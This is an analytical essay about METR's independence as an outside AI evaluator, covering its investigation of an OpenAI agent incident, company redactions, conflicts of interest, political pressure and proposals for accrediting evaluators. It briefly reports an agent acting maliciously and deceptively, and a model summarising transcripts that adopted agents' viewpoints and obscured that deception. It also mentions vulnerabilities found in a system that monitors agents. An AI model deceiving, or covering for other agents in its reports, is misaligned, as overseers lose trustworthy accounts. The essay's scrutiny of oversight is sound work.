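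Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 of the 1,300 transcripts per day, and many ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have.

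METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits. These credits seem less worrying than a fee of the same size, because METR could not pay salaries with them. But they still gave OpenAI influence over how thorough the work could be. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit for using its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which a less helpful company could have declined to do.

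### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, but it could not stop the investigators from describing the scope and terms of their work or from stating whether it had removed anything important. According to their summary, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. For example, their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others.

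The report's most revealing passage on independence is a footnote. METR needs good relations with the companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident. They admit that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They also changed some emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. Someone with access to both the private and public reports would learn more about METR's independence by comparing them than by reading a list of its donors.

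Readers on the forum LessWrong discussed these limits in their comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*. One wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The reader praised the investigators and wanted something like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The board also relies on manufacturers' engineers, who know the aircraft best, but it has legal powers to demand evidence and writes its own conclusions.

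The reader is right about the power but probably too harsh on the report. METR complained about the data until OpenAI produced more, and it listed many reasons to doubt its own findings. It is unlikely to have done either if it had wanted only to please OpenAI. The larger loss is that there were questions nobody outside the company could ask. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR estimates a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

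### More access and less to show for it

Anthropic has given METR more access than OpenAI has, on terms that changed quickly during the autumn of 2026. The older terms still applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they saw only Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed publication. The company made no redactions.

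Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced a different arrangement five days earlier, in which a METR team would get employee-like access and METR would publish its risk assessments. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members, with company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works on Anthropic's computers meets the financial conditions more easily than the operational one.

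METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, though with substantial uncertainty. But the report opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

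Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head for Britain and Ireland answered on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She refused to give the committee the full report because the missing information could help other AI developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work".

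An evaluator with deeper access sees more commercial secrets, so a company has more to remove before publication. Readers of the August report could at least examine thirty passages of raw reasoning, while readers of the November study have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see. As METR's access improves, it therefore matters more who its staff are, whom they know and where they used to work.

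One of the August investigators had already warned against relying on this kind of trust. Writing for herself and not for METR, Cotra (2026) argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature because companies do not make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there are no settled methods for checking the claims they do make. She thought researchers could not develop such methods while they depended on judgements whose basis was hidden.

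### A marriage, a new job and a small field

By September 2026 critics had singled out several evaluators, including people at METR, for their links to AI companies and to effective altruism. Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just moved to METR.

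A METR spokesperson answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and METR points out that it takes no money from the leading AI companies. The timing is a good answer to the charge that an investigator's husband sat on the board during the work, but it doesn't show whether he and OpenAI were already discussing the post in August. Publishing the date of the first approach would settle that. METR's policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot remove, and a spouse's talks about a board seat would clearly qualify.

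The reply about funding does not address the marriage or the new recruit, because people can feel loyal to a husband or former colleagues without being paid. It also does not address shares. Someone who leaves an AI company may still own part of it and could lose a lot of money if a report reduced its value. Selling the shares, or staying out of assessments of that company, would mostly solve this problem.

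AI companies and safety officials also told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well suited to judge what models can do. Both points are true, and the government institutes hired from the same group for the same reason. But they are reasons to manage conflicts of interest, since they imply that avoiding every conflict would leave almost nobody qualified.

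Staff who move from an evaluator to a company may be a bigger problem than those who move the other way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, says that companies have lured people away from reviewers with higher pay and shares, and that companies often paid the reviewers too, which METR says it does not allow. A researcher who hopes for a job at OpenAI next year has a reason to be gentle with it now, and disclosure forms don't cover such hopes.

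Close contact can also work against a company. OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI called it a "breach of trust", while the three accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Whoever is right, shared social circles can lead employees to pass on information the company wants kept private, as well as make evaluators more sympathetic to the company. The case may also make other employees more careful about talking to outsiders.

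### The campaign against effective altruism

The criticism of METR came during a wider attack by the Trump administration on effective altruism. The movement began around 2009 with a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities, and many of its members later went to work on AI safety. Forlini (2026) collects officials' statements in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. In mid-September a Department of War account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called its ideology dangerous.

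Forlini connects the campaign to AI regulation, which the administration opposes because it fears falling behind China and hurting the stock market. Attacking effective altruism is a way to discredit worries about AI before they lead to laws. The movement is also an easy target because its members are mostly young, male and highly educated, and 70% were left-leaning in a 2024 survey.

Some of the hostility has spread to the evaluators. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. METR does have links to effective altruism, because several of the funds that support it, such as Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, grew out of the movement.

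So far, METR has not visibly lost money, staff or access because of the campaign. The Senate received Painter's testimony two weeks after the Department of War's post, and Anthropic gave METR its new access two weeks after that. In October METR also published vulnerabilities that one of its staff and a Redwood researcher had found during three weeks of testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. However, METR had raised its $71 million before the campaign began. Anthropic is also a target, so its choice of METR is weak evidence of what a company anxious to please the White House would do.

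An evaluator with no ties to the movement might face the same hostility. METR exists to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. Officials who dismiss that worry as "doom" would probably dislike the same findings no matter who produced them.

A Politico poll that Forlini cites found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She suggests that anti-AI feeling has grown since the campaign started. But one poll can't show a rise, and anyone who became more worried that September had other reasons, including public warnings from the heads of the AI companies. The figure shows that the administration had not persuaded most people to dismiss the danger, but not whether they trust METR.

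### Who pays, who chooses and who can remove

The White House would prefer the industry to police itself. An official told Curi that the leading companies should first agree on what they want, and added, "These people are not 12-year-olds." Others have suggested letting American and Chinese companies review each other's models, or bringing in contractors such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI for its clients. A large contractor would have fewer ties to effective altruism but more reason to keep its customers happy.

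| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | Who chooses it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's present work | Donors, with free computing from companies | The company, with METR's agreement | The company, by ending access |
| Independent grantmaker (Council on Foreign Relations) | AI companies, through a non-profit | Left open | The grantmaker can stop the money, the company can stop access |
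| Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | Companies that opt in, through fees | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, by withdrawing accreditation |
| Industry standards body | Usually its member companies | Depends on the body's rules | The body, sometimes under government supervision |

METR has mostly solved the problem of depending on the companies' fees. The grantmaker could help smaller evaluators that still need those fees, but a company could still deny access to any evaluator it disliked.

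The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse under federal oversight that would set minimum standards and accredit evaluators that met them. Companies that joined would pay fees to support the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an evaluator to each audit. A company then could not choose a lenient evaluator or punish a strict one by hiring someone else next time.

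The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found good evidence for neutral assignment in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it does not show how much the assignment alone achieved. A second team can also check a smoke measurement by repeating it, whereas Cotra complains that there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

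The clearinghouse has two other weaknesses. Joining is voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out unless customers or the law gave them a reason to join. Evaluators would also become vulnerable to pressure from the government, even as they gained independence from the companies. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more open to partisan influence. An administration that campaigns against effective altruism has no formal way today to remove METR from Anthropic's offices, but it could press the clearinghouse to refuse METR accreditation.

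Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry standards body. American stockbrokers have long had one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which they fund. It writes rules for them and can expel those who break them, and a government agency supervises it. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls for Congress to authorise something similar for AI, with power to fund and certify evaluators and enforce standards. But the brokers' authority has thousands of member firms, so it doesn't depend much on any one of them. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and a body funded by their fees could hardly afford to lose one, so government supervision would matter more for AI than it does for brokers.

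Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would place evaluators under less control. They would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). That would make it easier for new evaluators to enter a small field, and no official could ban one by revoking its licence. But officials would also have no licence to revoke if a firm approved everything it saw. Whatever an evaluator found, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. On this point their view is understandable, because an evaluator's doubts would seldom amount to proof of imminent catastrophe.

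Changing who pays and chooses evaluators would not have given Byrne's committee the evidence it wanted, because a company with real trade secrets will always have some reason to keep an evaluator's best evidence private. A second evaluator, which the first did not choose, could read the same evidence under the same duty of confidentiality and publish whether it agrees. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, so it could try this without waiting for Congress.
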